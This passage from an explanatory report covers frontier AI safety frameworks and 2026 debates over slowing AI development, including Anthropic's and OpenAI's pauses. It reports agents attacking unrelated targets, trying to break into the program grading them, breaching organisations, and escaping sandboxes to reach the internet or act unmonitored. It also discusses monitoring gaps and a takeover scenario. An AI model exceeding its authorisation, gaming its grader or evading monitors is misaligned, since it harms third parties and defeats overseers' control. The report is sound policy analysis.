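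OpenAI's promise is stronger at the Critical level, where it would "halt further development" until it had specified adequate safeguards, whether or not it planned to release the model. But in April 2025 it had not yet written the standard those safeguards would have to meet. It also expected to revise the framework before any model reached that level, and those revisions could change the promise.

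One Critical threshold measures the pace of development directly. A model crosses it if it produces a generation of progress, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 to its o3, in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, or about four weeks instead of about twenty. The faster rate must last for several months, by which time OpenAI might have built three or more new generations. For earlier warning, the framework also counts an AI agent that does research better than any human scientist as crossing the threshold.

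OpenAI gave its release pace as one reason for revising the framework. It could now deploy better models "more often than ever", so it wanted automated tests that could keep up. It did not consider releasing models less often to leave more time for testing.

### What OpenAI may do if a rival is careless

Under its first framework, from December 2023, OpenAI could release a model only if the model's risk score after safeguards was "medium" or lower. The 2025 version drops the low and medium levels and instead requires that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. This is partly an improvement, because OpenAI now examines each safeguard separately. Previously it reran the same ability tests on the model with its safeguards on, a method it now calls flawed. However, the new version also leaves more to judgement.

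The more controversial change concerns competitors. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI announced, "we may adjust our requirements". It set these conditions:

- It has rigorously confirmed that the rival did this.
- The change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It acknowledges the change publicly.
- Its safeguards remain more protective than the rival's, and it shares information to support that claim.

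OpenAI reasoned that such a release would increase the danger to everyone and limit how much its own safeguards could achieve. This is sensible in a single case, because OpenAI prevents little by refusing to explain how to make a nerve agent if a rival's chatbot already explains it.

This rule becomes a problem when several developers follow it. If they all start with safeguards rated 8 out of 10 and one careless company releases a model rated 3, each of the others may drop to 4 and still truthfully say that it is more protective than that company. An attacker who fails with one model can then try several other weak ones. The condition about overall risk should prevent this, but each company would assess only its own contribution, which might look small.

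The advisory group also considers the risk from other companies' models whenever it judges whether safeguards are good enough. A rival's risky model can therefore affect the group's recommendation even if OpenAI never formally invokes the exception.

Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the exception and of OpenAI's decision to stop treating persuasion as a tracked risk. OpenAI wrote in the framework that persuasion does not meet its definition of severe harm and needs society-wide solutions. The Decoder noted that the revision came shortly after reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. Shorter reviews aren't necessarily worse, since automation saves time, but they make OpenAI's assurance of rigorous confirmation harder to accept without evidence.

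### Anthropic gives up its pledge to pause

Anthropic made the firmest promise. In September 2023, it committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risks "below acceptable levels". It grouped those measures into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter protection for more capable models.

Anthropic had loosened parts of its Responsible Scaling Policy before 2026. In October 2024 it extended the usual interval between full assessments from three months to six. In March 2025 it dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below. In May 2025, the month it first applied the stricter ASL-3 protections, it stopped requiring them to prevent sophisticated insiders from stealing model weights. Anthropic gave a reason for each change. For example, it said that testing every three months had left its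 teams too little time to improve the tests.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.0, changed the central promise:

| | May 2025 (version 2.2) | February 2026 (version 3.0) |
|---|---|---|
| Basic promise | No training or deployment of models capable of catastrophe without adequate safeguards | Modest plans that apply whatever rivals do; stronger measures only as recommendations for the whole industry |
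| If the required safeguards are not ready | Interim measures; failing those, withdraw the model or delete its weights, and pause training of equally capable models until security is adequate | Delay only in certain competitive situations |
| Protection of weights from state-level thieves | Required at a later threshold | Recommended for the industry |
| Next threshold for AI research | A model that can do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher | A model that can compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one |
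| Reporting | Reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards | A Risk Report every three to six months, which also covers some internal models |

The old pledge was never quite absolute. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the research institute GovAI, Williams and Freund found an escape clause in a footnote. At first it applied only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version widened it to cover any case in which a rival was passing one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. Many readers still thought the pledge was binding, and Anthropic did not correct them.

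Anthropic gave three reasons for the change. Its thresholds had proved ambiguous, which made it hard to persuade anyone else to act when a model approached one. Governments had turned towards competitiveness and growth. Anthropic also could not meet the highest security standards alone, and it cited a report in which the research institute RAND judged protection against the most capable states "currently not possible". Anthropic argued that if careful companies paused under these conditions, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Williams and Freund add that because crossing a threshold could mean a very expensive pause, the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to notice that it had crossed one.

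Version 3.0 still commits Anthropic to delay in two situations. If Anthropic has, or is about to have, a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead. If every competitor with such a model has strong safeguards and Anthropic's are worse, it will wait until its safeguards match theirs.

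Neither covers the situation Anthropic wrote the new policy for, in which a close rival has weak safeguards. Anthropic may then continue, but it must explain in a Risk Report how the comparison with its rivals affected the decision. If the comparison was important, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to look after the company's public mission, must both approve. These remaining promises still have triggers and actions, as level 3 requires, but one trigger is now Anthropic's opinion of its competitors, which outsiders will find even harder to check than a model's abilities.

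Williams and Freund disliked the update at first because they thought it made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They argued that an actual pause would have been a convincing alarm, whereas a report in which the company calls the risk too high but defends the release anyway would get much less attention. They worried that other companies would copy the weaker promise without the new reporting. They also argued that if only collective action can solve the problem, as Anthropic claimed, the company ought to campaign harder for regulation.

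They viewed the policy more favourably after studying it more closely. They particularly valued the Risk Reports, which also cover some models used only by Anthropic staff, and the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals. They also thought an honest policy was better than a promise the company would break, and noted that its existing safeguards stayed in place. Anthropic had also promised to make a significant effort to match a rival's safeguard if it was better and Anthropic could adopt it at similar cost. Their main remaining complaint was that Anthropic would mostly assess its own work, because the policy requires an outside review only when a model is highly capable and the company has removed important information from the public report.

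Anthropic credits the old policy with forcing it to build better filters against biological and chemical weapons, because it treated them as a condition of launch. The case for honesty is good, but it overlooks this benefit. Even if the company might have broken its old pledge, doing so would have been embarrassing. The new policy puts many of its future aims in the Roadmap, whose goals are "not hard commitments". Anthropic will grade itself on them in public, which puts some pressure on the company, though probably less than a rule that could delay a product.

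Anthropic's recommendations for the industry are stricter than anything it promises to do alone. For AI that can greatly speed up research, it recommends that developers have controls that even their own chief executives cannot bypass. Most safety frameworks do not cover oversight of the people in charge of the model. Anthropic made this a recommendation rather than a promise because it could not guarantee such measures in a competitive market. It had issued three further versions of the policy by 26 May 2026.

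### Evidence on whether companies kept their promises

Wang and colleagues divided the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats. They searched each of the 16 signatories' own public documents up to the end of 2024 and gave a point wherever they found enough evidence. Two of them separately scored all 480 pairs of company and question, and agreed on 363, or 75.6 per cent. They call this agreement substantial, but two people guessing at random would agree about half the time. The whole team settled the rest by discussion.

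The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic (80), Google (77), Microsoft (73), and Amazon and Meta (both 67). Apple came last with 13 per cent, although it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The top six companies were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier safety.

Results varied greatly between commitments:

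- Every company reported on what its models could do, which is also good marketing.
- Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government, through their agreements with the American AI Safety Institute.
- Eight companies scored zero on rewards for people who report flaws.
- Marking AI-generated content had the highest average, 92 per cent, partly because half the companies make no sound or images and received the points anyway. The other half averaged 84 per cent.

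Protection of model weights had the lowest average score. Wang and colleagues give it as 17 per cent in their summary and 22.9 per cent in their results, and only the lower figure fits their other numbers. They scored each of 16 companies on three questions, so the maximum total was 48 points. They report that 11 companies scored nothing and none scored more than two, so the other five could have had at most 10 points between them, or 20.8 per cent of the maximum.

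These scores are better evidence of what companies disclose than of what they do. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish anything. A company with excellent security would get zero if it kept quiet about it to avoid helping thieves. The scoring can also be generous. Meta earned a point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. A high score also doesn't show that the commitments changed anything, since a company might have done the same without them.

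METR's comparison asks a narrower question: what do the 12 published frameworks contain? All of them describe safeguards for deployment and some form of accountability, and nine set capability thresholds. They differ more on when a company would stop:

| Developer | Main risks covered | Conditions for halting deployment | Conditions for halting development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (2025 policy) | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; AI research; cyberattacks | Yes | Yes |
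| OpenAI | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; self-improvement | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | The same weapons as Anthropic; cyberattacks; manipulation; AI research; misalignment | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | Cyberattacks; chemical and biological weapons | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft | The same weapons as Anthropic; cyberattacks; advanced autonomy | Yes | Yes |
| Amazon | The same weapons as Anthropic; cyberattacks; AI research | Yes | No |
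| xAI | Malicious use; loss of control | Yes | No |
| NVIDIA | Cyberattacks; weapons; manipulation; large-scale discrimination | No | Yes |

Only six of the 12 frameworks have both kinds of condition: those of the first five companies in the table and of G42, a developer in the United Arab Emirates. All the signatories had promised both in Seoul, so half of the companies that published a framework, and 14 of the 20 that signed, had not written down their whole promise. This evidence is firm because the promise was to publish a document, which anyone can read. It is weaker evidence of how strong the conditions are, because a "yes" can mean a detailed procedure or a single vague sentence. METR also used a version of Anthropic's policy that still contained the pledge to pause, which was later removed.

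Outside experts grade companies for the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, using published material and the companies' answers to a survey. In the December 2025 edition, no company got more than a C+ overall. None, including those that expect to build AI far more capable than people, got more than a D for existential safety, which includes plans for keeping control of such AI. The institute campaigns for stricter limits on AI, and a low grade may reflect the experts' disagreement with a company's strategy rather than a broken promise.

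Developers released some models before publishing a safety report, or without publishing one. Google first released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, calling the release experimental, and published its model card, a summary of tests and limits, about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a safety report and said that the model was not at the frontier. It could point out that the White House commitments covered only models more powerful than its best. xAI launched Grok 4 that July and published a model card in August. Exceptions for experimental or non-frontier models matter because people were already using these models. The delays kept anyone outside the companies from seeing test results in time to object, but they do not show that the companies skipped the tests.

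Under Anthropic's 2026 policy, a third party is to check about once a year whether the company kept its main procedural commitments. The reviewer will not judge whether the resulting decisions were safe.

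## Developers ask for a slower pace, June to December 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, arguing that a careful company should not have to stop alone. By the end of November it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks without waiting for rivals to do the same, and its chief executive wanted a law to slow all developers. OpenAI twice suspended training of its latest models and proposed limits on how intelligent AI may become. Both companies kept releasing models in the meantime.

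### Why the companies changed their language

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for wanting a slower pace. One was recursive self-improvement, which he thought had sped up the whole industry since the summer. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June, describes how its staff went from writing code on laptops in 2021 to handing entire files to coding agents, and reports that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May. Code is probably the easiest part of research to hand over, so that figure overstates how much of the research AI does. A more useful measure is METR's finding in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, as reported in The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

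His other reason was that agents had begun to access external systems without permission. In the July attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents went after targets unrelated to their task and tried to break into the program that graded them. Anthropic's models had breached three organisations during tests. By late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity linked to its agents, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports.

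The Hugging Face attack did little economic damage. Amodei worried that within six to 12 months, a more capable swarm with the same disposition could use a network of hijacked computers to take over the entire internet, though that timetable is his own guess. The attack began in an evaluation, before any customer was involved, so a rule about release would not have prevented it. This helps explain why developers who had mostly discussed when to release a model began to discuss how fast to build the next one.

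Amodei also explained why he saw little sense in a pause in 2023, when campaigners first asked for one. Models then could not act coherently on their own or deceive people with much skill, so researchers would have learned little from the extra time. He compared studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. The models of 2026 misbehave in ways worth studying. The argument is decent, but it awkwardly implies that slowing down becomes worthwhile only once models are dangerous enough to learn from.

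### From aircraft tests to a slower industry

In June Amodei was still asking mainly for checks on release. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares frontier models to cars, aircraft and drugs. He wanted qualified outsiders to test every model above a threshold of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block or reverse a release. He thought stricter measures might become necessary if AI came to resemble nuclear material more than aircraft, but did not want to go further than the evidence supported.

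*When AI builds itself* raised the possibility of slowing development but said a meaningful slowdown would need "multiple well-resourced labs at or near the frontier, in multiple countries", as quoted in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. A company that will slow down only if everyone else does can say so with little risk to its plans. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that he didn't think the call was genuine, and that Elon Musk, for one, would never slow down.

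A few days later Sam Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed an international organisation that would coordinate the leading AI projects and could slow frontier development "when needed", so that safety and society could keep pace. The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"* points out the tension between this proposal and the post's own goals, which included building an automated AI researcher. OpenAI had scaled that goal back slightly. It had aimed for a fully autonomous researcher by March 2028, but now expected AI to do "a significant fraction" of its research by then, working with people. Altman and Pachocki did not offer to slow OpenAI down before such an organisation existed, so their proposal is a statement of aim, level 1 on the five-step scale.

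Amodei's September essay went further because part of it applied at once. He set out three steps:

1. Each frontier developer admits embedded evaluators, outside experts with access like an employee's.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law makes such agreements difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, and take the difficulty of checking compliance seriously.

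He added that pacing "does not mean halting model training". He hoped to gain an extra year or two before models reached critical abilities, and to use that time for alignment, the work of making models pursue the aims their developers intend.

Anthropic committed to the first step alone, and OpenAI followed. The evaluators would report incidents, check whether the company keeps its safety promises, and examine both how it trains models and how the finished models behave. Amodei cited the precedent of banking, where supervisors sometimes work inside the bank. Placing evaluators inside the company addresses a weakness in every promise in the previous chapter, because an outsider who reads only published reports cannot tell whether a company has stopped a training run.

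Anthropic agreed in October to an assessment by METR, and the White House accord of September recommended similar steps to the whole industry. But the blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, writes that the companies have not granted evaluators full employee-like access, partly to protect trade secrets. That is understandable, but a developer's most valuable secrets concern how it trains its models, which is what evaluators most need to see.

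### The five principles of 30 November

By late November, Amodei no longer thought voluntary steps were enough. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlines a law for frontier developers. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, a Spanish-language account, gives its five principles in some detail:

1. Developers assess a frontier model's alignment, monitoring and security when they start training it and when they start using it internally, as well as before release. They also report serious incidents.
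2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders test models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security. Regulators can block a release, a training run or internal use that poses an unacceptable risk.
3. Every frontier developer admits embedded evaluators.
4. A developer that has trained a much more capable model waits 60 to 90 days before using it to advance later frontier models.
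5. Regulators can stop a developer from training or deploying a model that passes a set capability threshold unless safety has improved to match.

The first two principles extend the June proposal beyond release to training and internal use. That would close the gap in European and Chinese law for unreleased models.

The fifth principle has the widest reach and the least detail. Amodei prefers it to a cap on computing power, but he proposes no thresholds and would let a qualified agency such as CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, set them. A cap is crude but fairly easy to check, whereas experts can disagree about whether a company's safety work has kept up with its model's abilities. Whoever sets the thresholds would therefore decide how much the law slows developers down.

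Amodei wants federal law to be "a floor rather than a ceiling", so that states could go further in most areas. Anthropic's June proposal would have left the states slightly less power. According to the company's summary, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, it would have let federal law override state law on the safety functions it covered. Amodei also wants developers to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they obeyed the new rules.

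Thezvi supports most of this but doubts that risk reports and audits would have much effect. He points out that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to satisfy California's law and keeps a separate one. A company that treats a report as paperwork can fill it in correctly without learning anything. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a chilly reception outside Anthropic. But *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) notes that Democrats, whose leaders want a bill on AI, take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027.

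### A speed limit on AI that builds AI

The fourth principle is new and unusually specific. Amodei distinguishes between AI that helps people with research and full recursive self-improvement, in which a model builds its successor with no human involvement. He thinks today's models cannot fully self-improve but may be able to soon, and calls full recursive self-improvement "dangerous and ill-advised" for any company. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that he compared the waiting period to a control rod, which keeps a nuclear reactor's chain reaction from growing out of control.

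The wait would begin when a developer finishes training a model much more capable than earlier ones. For the next 60 to 90 days, its researchers would be allowed to study the model and use it for safety work, but not to make later frontier models more capable. A qualified agency could extend the period. Researchers would meanwhile continue working with older models, so progress would slow but not stop.

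Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier of capabilities" before using it for research on improving the capabilities of future models. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), a Japanese report, adds that safety and security staff may use the model during the wait once the company has confirmed that internal use is safe. Amodei calls the rule an experiment and says the period may grow. The rule has a trigger and an action, so it is roughly level 3 on the scale, though Anthropic can end the experiment at any time.

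How much would each wait slow a developer down? Suppose that a company finishes a new frontier model every 120 days when its researchers can use the newest model from the first day. Suppose also that research goes *r* times as fast with the newest model as with the one before it. During a wait of *W* days the researchers use the older model and get through only *W*/*r* days' worth of work. The new cycle is then:

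T = 120 + W × (1 − 1/r)

If the newest model doubles the speed of research, a 60-day wait achieves 30 days' worth of work, and the cycle grows by the other 30. Rounded to whole days, the cycle becomes:

| Effect of the newest model on research | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 times as fast as with the previous model | 123 days | 132 days | 138 days |
| Twice as fast | 127 days | 150 days | 165 days |
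| No progress possible without the newest model | 134 days | 180 days | 210 days |

The top row is probably closest to the present. METR found that AI help of all kinds had not quite doubled the speed of improvement, so a single new model presumably adds less than that. On this estimate, Anthropic loses about three days in every 120 under its rule, and it may not lose even those if it would have spent the first two weeks testing the model anyway.

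The wait matters much more if AI takes over the research. Without it, a model that could build its successor in a day would lead to hundreds of generations a year. If each generation has to wait before it works on the next, a 14-day rule allows at most about 26 generations a year, a 60-day rule six and a 90-day rule four. The proposal would therefore limit the speed of runaway self-improvement but hardly slow ordinary research.

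Critics who want a real slowdown are unimpressed. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares Anthropic's offer to slowing a car from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He assumes for the sake of argument that six more generations of Claude would separate the start of self-improvement from dangerously capable AI. Six waits of 14 days add up to 12 weeks. Six waits at Amodei's legal minimum would add 360 days, and six at the upper figure would add 540. The 360 days would come close to the shorter end of the "year or two" Amodei hoped for in September, but only if research stops completely during each wait. On the assumptions in the top row of the table, six 90-day waits gain about 15 weeks.

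The exemption for safety work creates another difficulty. Engineers might use the new model to find errors in its successor's training code because those errors make the successor's behaviour hard to monitor, but correcting them may also speed up training. A manager could classify this work as safety research in good or bad faith. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on the programmer's blog Tech Trenches, objects that Anthropic itself decides where to draw the line between exempt and restricted research. An embedded evaluator with access to the logs could at least see which model did which job, so the speed limit depends heavily on the third principle.

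A law would also have to define "much more capable". With a high threshold, a developer could train a series of modestly better models without ever triggering the wait, while a low one would keep the developer waiting almost all the time and the regulator would spend its time on trivial updates.

### OpenAI's limit on intelligence

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published the company's own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, a few hours after Amodei's. It calls for shared industry standards that would limit how much smarter than people a superintelligence may be and require AI developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. The limits could rise as safety techniques improve and people become more capable. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), OpenAI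 wants the limits because it thinks even a perfectly aligned system could slip beyond human control.

In most safety frameworks, a superintelligent model is a success if it reliably does what its developer intends. Altman and Brockman argue that people might still not understand what such a model was doing well enough to remain in charge, so "controllable" has to include that understanding. In their proposal, "people" keep control, much like the "we" in the British prime minister's guardrails, but Altman and Brockman don't say who would set the limits on people's behalf.

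To measure capability they suggest perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text, together with other evaluations. For a text of *N* words, or parts of words, it is:

Perplexity = exp[ −(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ ]

Here pᵢ is the probability that the model assigned to the word that came next. A model that assigns each correct word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and one that assigns one in four has a perplexity of 4. A lower perplexity is better. OpenAI calls this measure its closest approximation to a model's IQ, and plans to publish its progress even though the figures are commercially sensitive.

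Perplexity is easy to measure and hard to dispute, provided that every company uses the same text and divides it into words in the same way. But it mainly measures what a model learns in pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of training, which uses a vast body of data. Later training can make a model much better at breaking into computers without improving its prediction of ordinary text. A limit "relative to people" would also seem to need a comparison with human ability, and there is no obvious way to convert perplexity into one.

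OpenAI's first threshold would depend on monitorability, meaning how well people can follow what a model is doing. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* traces this to a 22 November essay in which Pachocki asked for shared measures of progress and monitoring.

Both proposals use thresholds, but Amodei's also requires waiting periods. A developer with excellent monitoring could pass three of OpenAI's thresholds in three months, whereas Amodei's speed limit would make it wait after each big advance, however good its safeguards were. OpenAI's threshold would hold back a developer that cannot monitor its model indefinitely, while a waiting period alone would let it continue after 90 days. Amodei's fifth principle is meant to prevent that. He also wants Congress to make his rules compulsory, while OpenAI asks developers to work out common standards.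 Altman admitted that OpenAI's proposal was "a high-level idea" whose details "will matter a lot".

*Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) cites an Axios report that some Anthropic employees expect humanity to hand over authority safely to superintelligent systems. Amodei disputed the report and rejected the idea that people should surrender their free will to AI. If some employees do hold this view, outsiders cannot learn from the company leaders' promise of "control" what the people training the models are aiming for.

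### What stopped and what continued

In September, a research model at OpenAI exploited a wrongly configured system and got partial access to the internet. OpenAI responded by suspending both the training and the internal use of its strongest models. It resumed both on 1 October, 11 days later, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The public learned of the resumption on 23 October, so for three weeks outsiders could reasonably have believed that the pause was still in force.

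OpenAI used the time to have teams of agents try to escape from its restricted environments. They found previously unknown software flaws and errors in the company's settings, and some agents reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed these weaknesses and concluded that agents had no escape route they could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. That is a modest standard for a company whose agents had already attacked another firm. METR and Redwood Research, which also evaluates AI safety, had separately found several vulnerabilities in OpenAI's systems, including one that could have let an agent take hundreds of actions unmonitored. OpenAI told them it had patched all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

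The company had paused once before. Axios reported in August that OpenAI had stopped for two weeks the reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that prepares its latest models for release. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in September that OpenAI had also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which in internal tests did not reliably stay within what it was authorised to do. This was arguably the most costly of the three decisions, because the company gave up a product it could have sold.

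Anthropic's delay was different because no incident prompted it, according to Amodei. The company postponed the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January to improve the model's alignment and better protect its weights. It will wait longer if it isn't satisfied by then. It reassigned dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, with more than 100 to follow, and fixed over 18,000 internal security issues. It also delayed full internal use of one frontier model and paused the general release of new ones until it gets better at detecting misuse.

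Amodei calls the six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks would be half of a three-month lead. But UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that he acknowledges smaller-scale research continues, which makes up for some of the delay. Customers have hardly noticed the delay, as Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September, and Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November.

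Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. One of its managers, Logan Kilpatrick, had said in September that the company was seeing "early signs of recursive self-improvement".

| Developer | Words | Stopped or delayed | For how long | Continued | Who could check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Pacing, embedded evaluators, limits on superintelligence | Some training in August; training and internal use of its most capable models in September; release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Two weeks; 11 days; no new date given | GPT-6 Astra, released in September | METR and Redwood, in part; fixes not verified |
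| Anthropic | Pacing, embedded evaluators, five principles for a law | Pretraining of the next model; general release of new frontier models | At least six weeks; until misuse detection improves | Smaller research; Opus 5.5, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | METR, by agreement; no public record of the training dates |
| Google | Early signs of self-improvement | No announced pause | – | Four Gemini 4 models in about five weeks | American and British government testers, by agreement |
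| Meta | No need for a general slowdown | Launch of a Muse model | Length not announced | An open model, Muse Glimmer, released in August | Anyone, for the open model after release |
| xAI | Musk: "Dario is right" | No announced pause | – | Grok 4.6, released in August | American government testers, by agreement |

Companies that announce their decisions look better in the table. Google, for example, may have held back a model for months without telling anyone. Still, only OpenAI and Anthropic publicly paused any training, and each decided on its own when to resume.

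### Objections to pacing

Some in the industry suspect that the leading companies want rules because rules protect them. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the video start-up Argil quoted by Freedom Bunker, argues that firms with large legal teams get to write the regulation aimed at them and then use it to shut everyone else out. Amodei's proposal exempts smaller companies, so it would have little effect on Argil. The objection has some force for start-ups that want to reach the frontier, because they would have to pay for tests, audits and evaluators. It is weaker against the speed limit, which a company trying to protect its lead would not choose, because it holds back whoever is ahead and gives followers time to catch up.

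Le Pogam also complains that Amodei spends pages on aligning AI and none on aligning the officials who would hold the off switch. This is unfair to the three essays taken together, because in June Amodei wanted the power to block a release limited to four specific risks, with protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. But he now wants officials to be able to stop training and internal use as well. That same June, officials cut off foreign users of Anthropic's own models with an unpublished letter, which showed how they might use such a power. A law of this kind would need published criteria, a deadline for each decision and a right of appeal to a court, and Amodei has so far said more about the power than about these limits.

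The timing of the November essay also attracted suspicion. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, after a sale that raised $81.3 billion, and Amodei published the essay 11 days later. Tech Trenches points out that the prospectus, filed on 26 October, had already disclosed a pretraining delay of "more than a month" as a risk to investors. The essay presented the same delay as an example for the industry. The shares rose by about 7 per cent on the morning of the essay, although index funds were already due to buy them that day.

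The prospectus also supports Anthropic's account, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. For this reason, Tech Trenches accepts that the company did move something. Amodei had also called for a slower pace in September, at some risk to the coming share sale. The share price is therefore weak evidence about whether he is sincere, and no evidence about whether a waiting period is a good idea. The blog's stronger criticism is that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining begins.

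Mark Zuckerberg questioned whether a general slowdown was needed. ETV Bharat reported in September that he had pointed to Meta's own delay of a Muse model over safety and security concerns. On this view, each company can hold back a model when it finds a fault, without the others having to stop. This works when the developer notices the fault in time and the fault would mainly harm its own customers. It works less well when agents attack third parties during a test, or when a company checks less carefully because a rival is about to launch. Amodei wants the rules to be compulsory, as they are for aircraft and medicines, because he thinks a single developer that refuses to comply could endanger the public.

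Others say he asks for too little. The AI Futures Project's *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026) calls the essay a step in the right direction, but argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and probably an international agreement. The group would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, then try to negotiate an agreement. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for people to control.

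Amodei replies that a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes developers can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic "would stop" if it ever came to believe otherwise. He does not say what evidence would change the company's mind, which makes this promise weaker than the pledge to pause that Anthropic gave up in February.

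## Washington and Beijing respond, September to December 2026

The heads of American AI companies asked for a slower pace in September 2026. President Trump refused, and Chinese commentators suspected a trap. Even so, both governments began to talk more about the dangers of AI. Trump signed a safety accord with six companies, and he and Xi Jinping agreed that their countries would warn each other of serious AI incidents. Neither government limited how fast its own companies may train new models, but in November the US Commerce Department made it harder for Chinese companies to train new models.

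### "Whoever wins AI wins"

Trump argued that the United States led China in AI and had to stay ahead because "whoever wins AI wins" (quoted in Kumari, 2026, *AI slow down*). On 26 September he said the country was "not going to be putting on brakes", and three days later he vowed never to "stifle" AI, the Associated Press reported. The House Speaker, Mike Johnson, agreed that America would lose its edge over China under a moratorium and thought AI companies could regulate themselves. His remarks appear in *US AI Slow Down Tug-Of-War Designed to Contain China* (2026), a summary of Chinese commentary by the Russian state outlet Sputnik.

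Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who manages the relationship with China on AI, told a House committee in September that companies should decide for themselves whether to slow down but should be liable for what they build, according to The Korea Times' *US Treasury's Bessent to discuss AI, rare earths with China's He* (2026). He wanted "the optimal growth rate" and warned that large developers would capture their regulators, according to Yeni Şafak's *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China*. He proposed more open models as a remedy for regulatory capture.

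Liability could slow a careless company without officials choosing a speed. It works best when a court can trace the harm and the company can afford to pay for it, as when an agent wipes a hospital's records. It would do little about the disaster Amodei described, in which a swarm of agents takes over the internet, because the damage would exceed what any developer is worth. Liability is also harder to apply to open models, which Bessent supports. If a criminal downloads a model and removes its safeguards, a court would have to decide how much to blame the developer.

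### The White House accord, clause by clause

On 29 September Trump signed the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence" with Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of xAI. The accord is subtitled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*. Microsoft and Amazon, which joined the White House commitments of 2023, did not sign.

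The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the main clauses. Each company promises four "layers of controls and audits":

1. It monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, particularly for cyber, biological and chemical threats, and ensures that they "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
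2. It gives an internal team the job of checking that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. It works with an independent external auditor or evaluator, who assesses the same controls.
4. It appoints an independent committee of its board, which receives reports from the internal team and the auditors and makes sure the company acts on them.

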